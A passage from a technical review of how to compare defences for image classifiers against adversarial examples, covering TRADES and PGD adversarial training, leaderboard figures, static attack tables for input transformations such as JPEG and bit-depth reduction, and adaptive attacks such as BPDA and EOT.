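where $\phi$ is a loss that falls as its argument grows. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving $x$ and $x'$ the same answer, and it pushes the boundary away from the data. The correct label does not appear in the second term, so the attack inside TRADES looks for an image that the network treats differently from the original, even if the original answer was wrong. With more than two classes, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, the second term becomes a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for the two images, and a few projected-gradient steps maximise it.

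A small $\lambda$, or a large $\beta$, favours robustness over clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of length $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the second as it shrinks. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but its attacker moves inputs to where the correct label is different. Changing the pixels in a photograph of a cat by 8 levels doesn't change its correct label, so the example doesn't show whether the loss of clean accuracy on real images is unavoidable.

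Two TRADES models trained with different $\lambda$ should be treated as separate defences, and the table should list $\lambda$ for each. The setting can also affect whether the measurement is sound. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes later work that found gradient masking in TRADES under certain settings, meaning that the gradient no longer usefully guides the attacker.

### Why "adversarial training" is not one baseline

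Training on FGSM examples needs one attack step where the recipe above needs seven. Mądry and colleagues found that it failed at a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. FGSM produced such a narrow set of examples that the network overfitted to them, did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, one-step training is reasonable because the loss is close to linear around each image and FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD. Later researchers also fixed the one-step method. *Fast is better than free* trains on one-step examples from a random starting point, and *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a network from that paper at 43.21% robust accuracy. A row labelled "FGSM training" could therefore refer to an ineffective defence or a respectable one.

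Ensemble adversarial training, from Tramèr and colleagues, adds adversarial examples made against other, already trained networks to the training data. A network that trains only on its own one-step examples can lower its loss by learning a gradient that points the wrong way, but it cannot change the gradients of other networks. The method is meant for black-box attacks and does badly against white-box ones. According to Mądry and colleagues, PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks. Guo and colleagues compared their transformations with a network of this type.

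*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports how much this can matter for a related method, cascade adversarial training. This method generates adversarial examples with an iterative attack on one network, then trains a second network on those and on one-step examples. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, the second network had about 15% robust accuracy, compared with more than 70% for PGD training.

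An iterative inner attack can also be too weak. Athalye and colleagues tested a network that received each colour value as a row of on/off thresholds and had been trained against an attack built for that encoding. Its accuracy was 80% against the training attack but 30% against the researchers' attack, well below that of an ordinary PGD-trained network.

Architecture and data make a further difference. These are RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, in per cent:

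| Network | Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.48 | 62.76 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Generated (2021) | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Generated (2021) | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Generated, better diffusion model (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 |

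The first three rows come from one paper, in which additional real images raised the largest network's robust accuracy by almost nine points. Training recipes changed between papers, so the later gains are not all due to data. Still, a small network trained with generated images beats a much larger one trained without them. The diffusion model in these rows only supplies training images and, unlike a learned denoiser, does not clean the test image.

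The training recipe affects robustness even when the architecture is the same. Croce and colleagues list three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 26.24%, 29.22% and 34.96% at 4/255.

### From 47% to the present leaderboard

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and measured 47% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The model was one of only two defences whose claimed robustness they could not reduce, and they concluded that it did not rely on misleading gradients. The 47% became a common reference point but is now out of date. Mądry and colleagues had already lowered the model's accuracy to 45.8% with 20 PGD steps, and the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020 lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

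TRADES also lost a few points of robust accuracy under stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues claimed about 57%, and the leaderboard gives 53.08%. TRADES still leads the other model by nine points.

The best entries in Croce and colleagues' tables, as of May 2026, are far ahead of both:

| Test | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
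| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 one, so the two $L_\infty$ rows do not show how much harder ImageNet is. Which model is best also depends on the scoring. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses only AutoAttack scores and names a different CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse, with 75.28%. Croce and colleagues use the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, and they list MeanSparse at 73.10%, just behind the network in the table. Bunzel also points out that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

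### The price in clean accuracy and computing time

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy but seldom report the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench. Their clean accuracy is lower than that of an ordinarily trained network with the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$ 8/255, 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 at $L_2$ 0.5, 8.52 points on ImageNet, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. About half of his comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For CIFAR-10 at $L_\infty$, exact matches alone give an average gap of 7.92 points, so the substitutions seem to have little effect there.

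These averages include many old models. The current CIFAR-10 leader is only about one point below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Croce and colleagues list at 94.78%. But the leader is a much larger network, and an ordinary network of that size might well do better.

Clean accuracy on ResNet-50 gives a rough comparison with the input transformations. The strongest adversarially trained ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 64.02% clean accuracy on ImageNet, against 76.52% for the ordinary model. That loss of 12.5 points is slightly more than the ten or so that Guo and colleagues lost with total-variation minimisation.

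Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training, mainly because of the inner loop. Seven attack steps and one weight update need eight forward and backward passes per batch, while ordinary training needs one and FGSM training needs two. A wider network increases computing time further, and additional data may too. The 2021 models in the table above used 100 million generated images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues still cited the difficulty of adversarial training at ImageNet scale as a limitation. The finished model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size, which is an advantage over defences that must rebuild or denoise each image first.

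### Outside the trained norm and budget

Mądry and colleagues found that robust accuracy at budgets below the one used in training was equal to or better than at the training budget. There is no such assurance at larger budgets, and their MNIST network, trained at 0.3, failed abruptly soon after that point. Testing at a much smaller budget than the training budget is also unfair, though less obviously, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in exchange for robustness that the test doesn't measure. Xu and colleagues' FGSM and BIM budgets on CIFAR-10 were only half and a quarter of the usual training budget.

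A change of norm is more serious. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the largest change the network sees during $L_\infty$ training at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on $L_\infty$ examples gives limited robustness under other distances. Mądry and colleagues reported that their $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network was robust to large $L_2$ changes, but they tested this only with PGD, and a different attack might have reduced its accuracy further.

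Adversarial training also doesn't reliably help with ordinary image damage. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. They say adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of damage.

### Choosing a fair entrant

The main adversarially trained model should have the same architecture and training data as the classifier behind the input transformations. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the existing model with 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy is suitable. A matching model is harder to find for CIFAR-10, because most of the strong downloadable models were trained on additional or generated images. Authors can either adversarially train their own model on the standard data or train the classifier behind the transformations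 on the same additional images.

The table or its caption should then state:

- the norm and perturbation budget used in training, with the scale
- the inner attack, its number of steps and its step size
- the objective, with $\lambda$ or $\beta$ for TRADES
- any additional or generated data.

The comparison should include a recent leading model alongside the 2018 one, and state the recent model's size and training data. The 2018 model allows comparison with older papers, but it is a weak baseline on its own. A transformation that kept 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would score 16 points above the 2018 model but nearly 14 points below the current leader.

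Leaderboard figures can't replace running these models, because the transformations have no comparable published scores. RobustBench generally excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop, which rules out bit-depth reduction and total-variation minimisation. The published figures are still useful for checking the attack. FGSM left Mądry and colleagues' model with 56.1% accuracy, twelve points above its AutoAttack score, so an attack that leaves a downloaded copy at 56.1% or higher is too weak to rank the other defences.

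## Running every defence against the same static attacks

The way to compare defences that takes the least computation is to attack the undefended classifier once, save the adversarial images and test every defence on them. The best-known rankings of input transformations come mostly from this method.

### The procedure

1. Choose test images that the undefended classifier labels correctly.
2. Run every attack in the suite on the undefended classifier. Record how often each succeeds and how much it changes the image.
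3. Clip the results to the legal range and round them to 8 bits per channel, so that they are images someone could actually save and send.
4. Pass each saved image through each defence, classify the output and record the share of correct labels.
5. Do the same with the clean test images.

Xu and colleagues ran eleven attacks on the first 100 correctly classified images in each dataset, then tested every filter on the resulting pictures. Nearly all the computing time goes into the attacks. Based on their times per image, a single desktop computer would need about 36 hours to attack the CIFAR-10 images and about 60 hours for ImageNet. After that, testing another filter on CIFAR-10 only requires filtering and classifying 1,100 small pictures. Using the same pictures for every filter also means that none can score higher because it was given easier ones.

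A filter sits in front of an unchanged network, so it is clear which network to attack. Adversarial training produces a different network, and the attacker can use either the original or the new one. Images computed on the original network test whether the attack transfers to the adversarially trained one, while images computed on the adversarially trained network test it against an attacker with full access to the defence. "The same attacks" can therefore mean the same saved images or the same attack code run on different networks, so each row of a results table needs a note of which network the attacker used.

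The NIPS 2017 competition applied the procedure to attacks and defences from many teams. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers ran every attack on one dataset, then ran every defence on all the resulting images. They scored defences by the number of images classified correctly and attacks by the number of times they fooled a defence. Researchers often can't easily tell whether a new defence works or would fail against an attack they haven't tried, and the organisers wanted to solve this problem. Attacks written by rivals make the test harder, but each attack produced one set of images for all the defences, so no team could tailor its images to a particular defence.

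### Why different filters stop different attacks

The table below shows some of Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results and the average size of each attack's changes to the images. "Next" and "least likely" are the target classes.

| Attack | Largest change | $L_2$ distance | Pixels changed (%) | 4-bit colour (%) | Median 2×2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.37 | 99.3 | 29 | 56 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$, next | 0.012 | 0.45 | 99.0 | 69 | 84 |
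| Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$, least likely | 0.014 | 0.53 | 99.5 | 74 | 86 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, next | 0.034 | 0.29 | 76.8 | 84 | 87 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$, least likely | 0.042 | 0.36 | 85.5 | 84 | 83 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$, next | 0.650 | 2.10 | 1.9 | 7 | 88 |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_0$, least likely | 0.712 | 2.53 | 2.4 | 10 | 85 |
| JSMA, next | 0.896 | 4.95 | 7.9 | 23 | 84 |
| JSMA, least likely | 0.904 | 5.49 | 9.8 | 20 | 76 |

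The 4-bit filter restores the right label on 69–84% of images from the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but on only 7–10% from the $L_0$ version. At 4 bits, neighbouring levels are 0.067 apart. The $L_\infty$ attack changes values by about 0.013 at most, so if pixel values are spread evenly, roughly four in five still round to the same level and the rest jump by a full level. The network then receives scattered jumps instead of the pattern the attacker computed. The $L_0$ attack changes only 19 to 25 of the 1,024 pixels, but its largest changes span about ten levels. Rounding moves a value by half a level at most, so these large changes reach the network almost unaltered.

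The 2×2 median filter restores 85–88% of the images from the $L_0$ attack, because a changed pixel is usually the only one in its window. If 19 changed pixels were placed at random, about one window in 500 would contain two or more of them. JSMA changes 81 to 100 pixels, which would raise the share to between one in 30 and one in 20. Among the $L_0$ attacks, the filter scores lowest against the JSMA version that changes the most pixels. It also does well against attacks that change nearly every pixel, presumably because neighbouring changes often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

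The size of the changes doesn't fully explain the results. BIM makes smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner $L_\infty$ attack on both measures of distance, yet the 4-bit filter restores only 29% of BIM's images. BIM keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs, while the Carlini–Wagner attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds. Their images are therefore probably misclassified by a smaller margin, which makes the error easier for a filter to undo. This may not be the whole explanation, since Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce high-confidence errors.

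Bit-depth reduction also fails less completely against $L_0$ attacks on ImageNet, where the 4-bit filter restored 38% of images when the Carlini–Wagner $L_0$ attack targeted the next class and 67% when it targeted the least likely one. The 2×2 median filter restored 85% in both cases.

Xu and colleagues proposed their filters mainly for detecting attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination of three filters caught 84.5% of the successful adversarial images, but only 20.8% of those from FGSM. A detection rate like this should be in a separate column from robust accuracy, because the detector rejects the image without giving it the right label.

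### A binary filter against adversarial training

Xu and colleagues also compared a 1-bit filter with adversarial training on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They tested three systems: an ordinary network behind the filter, an adversarially trained network, and the adversarially trained network behind the filter. The adversarially trained network had two versions, one trained on FGSM examples and the other on PGD examples, both at a budget of 0.3.

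Against FGSM at 0.3, the filter scored 93.03% and the FGSM-trained network 92.38%. Against PGD, the PGD-trained network beat the filter at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.4, the filter scored 87.60%, the PGD-trained network 14.84%, and the two together 94.21%.

The budget of 0.4 suits the filter, because most MNIST pixels start below 0.1 or above 0.9 and a change of 0.4 can't carry them across the filter's threshold of 0.5. The adversarial training used changes of at most 0.3. Any budget between 0.3 and 0.5 is therefore larger than the network was trained to resist, but the filter can still remove changes of that size from a black or white pixel.

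Xu and colleagues do not say which network they attacked with PGD in this experiment. They probably attacked the adversarially trained network directly for its own row, because a score of 14.84% would be surprising for images transferred from an ordinary network, and Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse just above 0.3 when they attacked their network directly. If so, the attacker knew the adversarially trained network's whole defence but did not know about the filter in the other two systems. The 94.21% then shows that the filter removes PGD changes computed without it, but not that the combination would resist an attacker who knew about both parts.

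### Retraining on transformed images

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found that the ranking of the defences depended on which network the attacker had and which network classified the images. They tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total-variation minimisation, cropping and image quilting. Cropping takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions. Image quilting replaces each 5×5 patch of the input with a similar one from a library of a million patches cut from clean training images.

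They measured an attack's strength by the normalised $L_2$-dissimilarity, which is the $L_2$ distance between an original image and its attacked version, divided by the $L_2$ norm of the original. They averaged this ratio over all images. If an attack moves every value by the same amount and the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, a dissimilarity of 0.06 means a shift of 0.03, or nearly 8 levels out of 255. Because the measure is an average, some images may change much more than others.

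| Set-up | Network attacked | Network classifying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform at test time only | Ordinary | Ordinary | Cropping leads with 40–60% correct; total-variation minimisation and quilting reach 30–40% |
| Retrain on transformed images | Ordinary | Retrained | All improve greatly; quilting is particularly strong against large changes |
| Attack the retrained network | Retrained | Retrained | Cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting reach up to 50%; bit-depth reduction and JPEG are weak |

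In all three set-ups, the attacker ignores the transformation. The undefended ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76%, so a transformation could restore accuracy to roughly that level at most.

When Guo and colleagues transformed the images only at test time, cropping had an advantage because the ordinary network had already trained on random crops. Retraining removed this advantage by giving each of the other transformations a network trained on its output. It also made the attack easier to resist, because the saved images had been made to fool the ordinary network and were now being tested on a different one.

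The quilting results show how much this second effect contributes. At a dissimilarity of 0.06, the retrained ResNet-50 with quilting classified 64–66% of images correctly when the attacks used the ordinary network, and 31–40% when they used the retrained network. Clean accuracy was almost the same in both experiments (70.07% and 69.66%), so quilting lost 26 to 34 points, depending on the attack, because the attacks used the retrained network. Quilting was the strongest defence against large changes in the first experiment, but in the second it was the weakest of the three leading transformations on three of the four attacks.

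Guo and colleagues found that when adversarial images computed on a ResNet-50 were passed to a different kind of network, accuracy could rise by another 2–3 points, while combining several transformations raised it by 1–2. Their best system, an Inception-v4 with cropping, total-variation minimisation and quilting, scored around 71% on all four attacks. The attacker in that test had neither the right weights nor the right architecture, so the figure is not comparable to a white-box result for adversarial training.

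### Transformations against ensemble adversarial training

Guo and colleagues then compared their defences with a network that Tramèr and colleagues had released, which was trained on FGSM examples made against two networks. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly at a dissimilarity of 0.06.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
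| Cropping | 65.41 | 49.52 | 43.89 | 44.92 | 41.06 |
| Total-variation minimisation | 66.29 | 31.37 | 40.99 | 44.69 | 48.41 |
| Quilting | 69.66 | 39.55 | 33.22 | 34.54 | 30.51 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3 | 69.15 | 5.07 | 1.84 | 22.23 |

Ensemble adversarial training does much better than the transformations against FGSM but worse than all of them against the other three attacks. Guo and colleagues conclude that their defences are 18 to 24 times as robust as ensemble adversarial training against DeepFool. These ratios are so large mainly because their denominator, 1.84%, is close to zero, and the difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

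The comparison is unfair to ensemble adversarial training, because the attacker had full access to that defence but did not know about the transformations. It also tests a method designed for transferred attacks against direct ones. Guo and colleagues argue that their own defences are also at a disadvantage, because ensemble training assumes some knowledge of the attack. This is true for FGSM, but that knowledge does little to help the network against the other three attacks.

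The architectures also differ, and the paper is inconsistent about one of them. The ensemble-trained network is an Inception-ResNet-v2 in the text but an Inception-v4 in the table's caption. The text is probably right, since it also lists the networks used to make the training examples, but anyone repeating the experiment has to check. Either way, the ensemble-trained network starts 10 to 15 points ahead on clean images. Measured as a drop from clean accuracy, FGSM lowers its accuracy by 11 points and that of total-variation minimisation by 35.

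The 1.84% is also a poor guide to adversarial training in general, because the table includes no PGD-trained network. A fairer comparison would add a PGD-trained ResNet-50 and give the attacker access to the transformations.

### Where JPEG ranks

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against FGSM on the ImageNet validation images. They used OverFeat, an older network with 58% accuracy on clean images.

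| FGSM budget (0–255 scale) | Accuracy without JPEG (%) | Accuracy with JPEG (%) | Share of the lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 48 | 71% |
| 5 | 11 | 26 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 16% |

JPEG looks like a useful defence at a budget of 1, but at 10 the network still misclassifies five images in six, although Dziugaite and colleagues describe even these changes as barely visible to an untrained eye. A table with only the smallest budget would have made JPEG look much more effective.

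They also included the images that OverFeat had misclassified before the attack, and computed each attack against the label the network had chosen, even when it was wrong. Pushing an image away from a wrong label can occasionally lead the network to the correct one, so the accuracies under attack may be slightly too high. Using only correctly classified images avoids this.

A broader test comes from Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*. They compared JPEG with other methods that rewrite an image as a sum of simple patterns and discard or shrink some of them. One was a low-pass filter, which weakens fine patterns. Others kept only the main components of the image or of small patches from it. Soft-thresholding used wavelets, which are small localised waves of different sizes, and replaced each coefficient $c$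 by

$$\eta(c)=\mathrm{sgn}(c)\,\max\{0,\,|c|-t\},$$

so that coefficients smaller than the threshold $t$ vanished and larger ones shrank by $t$.

One study computed FGSM, I-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attacks on an Inception-v3 network, using 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. The same network, not retrained for any defence, then classified the filtered images. JPEG matched or beat the other methods in most cases, but soft-thresholding and the patch-based method did better against large FGSM perturbations.

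The ranking of the defences was less clear when an Inception-v4 network classified the images. Below a dissimilarity of about 0.08, the transferred attacks did so little damage that none of the defences helped. Above that level, JPEG did best against FGSM and I-FGSM but poorly against the Carlini–Wagner attack, against which soft-thresholding was effective. Shaham and colleagues also ran two attacks that accounted for the defence. JPEG did best against both, but they were one-step attacks, which are a weak test.

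Although JPEG led against the attacks, it lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 88.3%, while soft-thresholding lowered it to 91.1%. Shaham and colleagues had chosen each defence's settings for the best results against an attacker who did not know about it. For JPEG this meant quality 23, at which the common encoder's quantization steps are more than four times as large as at quality 75. They mention no separate set of images for choosing the settings, so the scores may be somewhat optimistic for all the defences.

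JPEG came first in the comparison by Shaham and colleagues and was weak in the one by Guo and colleagues, but these results do not contradict each other because the tests differed. Shaham and colleagues compressed images much more strongly and did not test cropping, total-variation minimisation, quilting or a median filter. Guo and colleagues used quality 75 and found JPEG weak when the attacker had access to the network retrained for it.

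### A comparison built with a toolbox

Software libraries make it possible to run many more combinations. Jankovic's TU Wien thesis, *Comparison and Evaluation of the attacks and defenses against Adversarial attacks* (2021), uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to test seven attacks, each with up to three kinds of target, against median smoothing, JPEG compression, total-variation minimisation and every combination of these defences. The thesis compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and three ordinary networks on ImageNet. It reports the attacks' success rates on images that each network had classified correctly.

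The attacks seem to have used each network without its filters. Among untargeted attacks on ImageNet, median smoothing worked best against those that changed the image little, such as Carlini–Wagner. It made almost no difference to Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, or to the Shadow attack, which makes large but smooth changes. JPEG roughly halved the attacks' success rates on average. Jankovic concludes that these filters protect best against small changes in $L_2$, which fits Dziugaite's JPEG results at different perturbation sizes. Combining filters did not always help, and median smoothing with total-variation minimisation did worse than either alone.

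On ImageNet, most of the targeted attacks rarely succeeded even against the undefended networks, so their low success rates against the filters are weak evidence that the filters work. The Carlini–Wagner attacks are a better test, because without a defence they made two of the three networks predict the least likely class on more than 80% of images. Median smoothing and total-variation minimisation cut this success rate almost to zero, but with JPEG the $L_\infty$ version still succeeded on 16.6% of images for the ResNet-50.

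Jankovic finds that adversarial training and the filters give similar robustness, but adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more, from 95.1% to 83.0%. One table in the thesis swaps these two figures. The similarity depends heavily on the attack. With JPEG compression in front of both CIFAR-10 networks, the untargeted Shadow attack succeeded on 79.3% of images for the ordinary network and 23.1% for the adversarially trained one. With median smoothing and JPEG together, the adversarially trained network did worse against Auto-PGD, which succeeded on about 95% of images, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary network.

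The size of the changes may explain part of this. In the targeted tests, Auto-PGD's images for the adversarially trained network were at an $L_2$ distance of about 4.7 from the originals. If that is on the 0–1 scale, it is more than two and a half times the largest distance possible within the usual training budget of 8/255. The description of the experiments gives neither the attacks' budgets nor the filters' settings, so a reader can't confirm this or tell whether JPEG ran at the toolbox's default quality of 50.

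### What a static table can support

A poor score against a static attack is conclusive for the attack and budget used. An attacker who learns about the defence can still send the same images, so their best attack can't get weaker. OverFeat with JPEG at quality 75 scored 17% against FGSM at a budget of 10, and it can't score higher against the best adaptive attack at that budget. Static attacks are therefore a good first test, because an attacker doesn't need to adapt to a defence that already fails them.

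A good score against static attacks supports a narrower claim, about attackers who do not know the defence or do not have the right network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) describes one such attacker, a non-adaptive black-box attacker who knows what kind of data the target was trained on. This attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, attacks the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target. A table of static-attack results measures resistance to this attacker if the attack images were made using a plausible substitute.

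Even for that purpose, the images should be hard to defend against. Carlini and Wagner recommend making high-confidence adversarial examples on an unsecured model and showing that they fail on the secured one. Guo and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues both set the confidence margin $\kappa$ to zero and enlarged the finished perturbation instead. Enlarging it may also raise the network's confidence in the wrong label, but the attack did not optimise for this. A defence that resists these images might still fail against ones made with a larger margin.

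Carlini and Wagner ask for a second test, a powerful attack aimed directly at the secured model. A static table omits this test for every defence with a filter. It can rank filters against saved images, but it can't show which would do best against an attacker who knew about them, or whether any would then beat adversarial training.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports attacks built separately for each defence. Its authors first read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, then designed a loss that gradient descent could use against the defence, and revised the attack after each attempt. They hold that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong evaluation of this kind, but they do not claim that the defences' techniques are worthless.

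Guo and colleagues expected total-variation minimisation and quilting to hold up best against attackers who know the transformation, because both are random and difficult to differentiate. They expected median filtering, the best single filter in Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They did not test these predictions, since none of their attacks used the transformation, and they left attacks designed to get around their defences to future work.

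## Adapting the attack to each input transformation

A gradient attack relies on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Several input transformations remove this information without making the classifier much harder to fool. An attacker who knows the transformation can usually find a good enough substitute for the missing gradient, and accuracy then falls far below the static results, often to almost zero.

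### Why an ordinary gradient attack fails

Write $z = T(x)$ for the transformed image that reaches the network. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x), y) = \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J(\theta, z, y).$$

The gradient of the defended network is the product of the transformation's derivative, which describes how its output responds to its input, and the undefended network's ordinary gradient at the transformed image. For bit-depth reduction, the derivative is zero almost everywhere. At 3 bits, every value between 0.357 and 0.5 becomes 0.429, so a tiny change to a pixel at 0.40 has no effect. The product is then zero for every pixel, and PGD, which moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, stays at its starting point. Larger changes can still have an effect. Raising a pixel from 0.34 to just above 0.357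 changes its transformed value from 0.286 to 0.429. Adversarial examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them by following this gradient.

Total-variation minimisation is also random, so the gradient changes with each random draw. An attack that follows the gradient for one draw fits the image to that draw, but the defender then classifies the image using a different one.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences designed in a way that leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Gradient masking is a wider term that also covers networks that learn to produce misleading gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of obfuscation. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as when a defence uses rounding. Stochastic gradients depend on a random draw. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running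 a network many times in a row, and matter mainly for learned denoisers.

### BPDA

The backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real transformation forwards to get the image and the loss. On the way back, the attacker uses the derivative of a similar but differentiable function $S$:

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x), y) \approx \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z J(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z = T(x)}.$$

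Most input transformations return an image close to the original, so the simplest substitute is the identity, $S(x) = x$. The first factor then disappears:

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x), y) \approx \nabla_z J(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z = T(x)}.$$

In practice, the attacker transforms the image, computes the undefended network's gradient at the result and applies it to the untransformed image.

Take the pixel at 0.34 again, with 3-bit colour, a budget of 0.031 and steps of 2/255. If the gradient at the transformed image favours a brighter pixel, the first two steps raise the pixel to 0.348 and then 0.356, which both still round to 0.286. The third step raises it to 0.364, past the rounding threshold, so it rounds to 0.429. PGD with the true gradient would not have moved the pixel at all. A pixel at 0.40 rounds to 0.429 throughout, because the budget is too small for it to reach the next threshold.

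The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, depending on the attack, and they argue that a threat model should allow the attacker at least several thousand.

They also found that the real transformation has to stay in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one of the defences they attacked and many times less effective against another.

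Using the identity on the backward pass does not work for every defence. The network with on/off colour thresholds, for example, takes an input of a different shape from the image, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each on/off step with a ramp on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, this network had kept 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 against its designers' attack. The BPDA attack reduced its accuracy to 1% at half that budget.

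### EOT

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker doesn't know which draw the defender will make but does know the distribution of the draws, and attacks the average loss over it. If $T_r$ is the transformation with random draw $r$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[J(\theta, T_r(x), y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\nabla_x J(\theta, T_r(x), y)\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x J(\theta, T_{r_j}(x), y).$$

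Each step of the attack averages the gradients from $k$ fresh draws of the defence's randomness, so it takes about $k$ times as much computation as an ordinary step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws gave a useful gradient against a defence that randomly switches off neurons inside the network.

If the transformation is also non-differentiable, the attacker applies BPDA to each draw. With the identity as the substitute, the gradient becomes

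$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_z J(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z = T_{r_j}(x)}.$$

An attack that uses too few random draws, or the same ones every time, makes a random defence look stronger than it is. Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each image by a random amount and padding it at random. They attacked a small fixed set of these patterns, measured 32.8% accuracy and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT over the whole distribution and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times they tested it. A comparison that includes random defences needs a rule of this kind, because the network may misclassify the same image on some draws and not on others.

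### Which method for which transformation

| Transformation | Problem with the gradient | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | None | Differentiate through the filter |
| Non-local means | None in the formula, but image libraries may not supply a gradient | Rewrite in differentiable code, or BPDA |
| Bit-depth reduction | Zero almost everywhere | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Zero almost everywhere, because of rounding | BPDA, or a differentiable JPEG |
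| Random cropping and rescaling | Changes with each draw | EOT |
| Total-variation minimisation, quilting | Not differentiable, and changes with each draw | BPDA with EOT |

A median filter outputs the value of one pixel in its window. The derivative is 1 for that pixel and 0 for the others, so the attack can use the gradient directly. He et al. treated the filter as part of the classifier. They had to write their own version because TensorFlow, the software they were using, did not have a median filter.

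JPEG gives the attacker more choice. Its colour conversion and cosine transform are already differentiable, so a differentiable JPEG only has to replace the rounding of the coefficients. Shin and Song, who used this to get around JPEG defences in 2017, replaced the rounded value $[c]$ of a coefficient $c$ with

$$[c] + (c - [c])^3.$$

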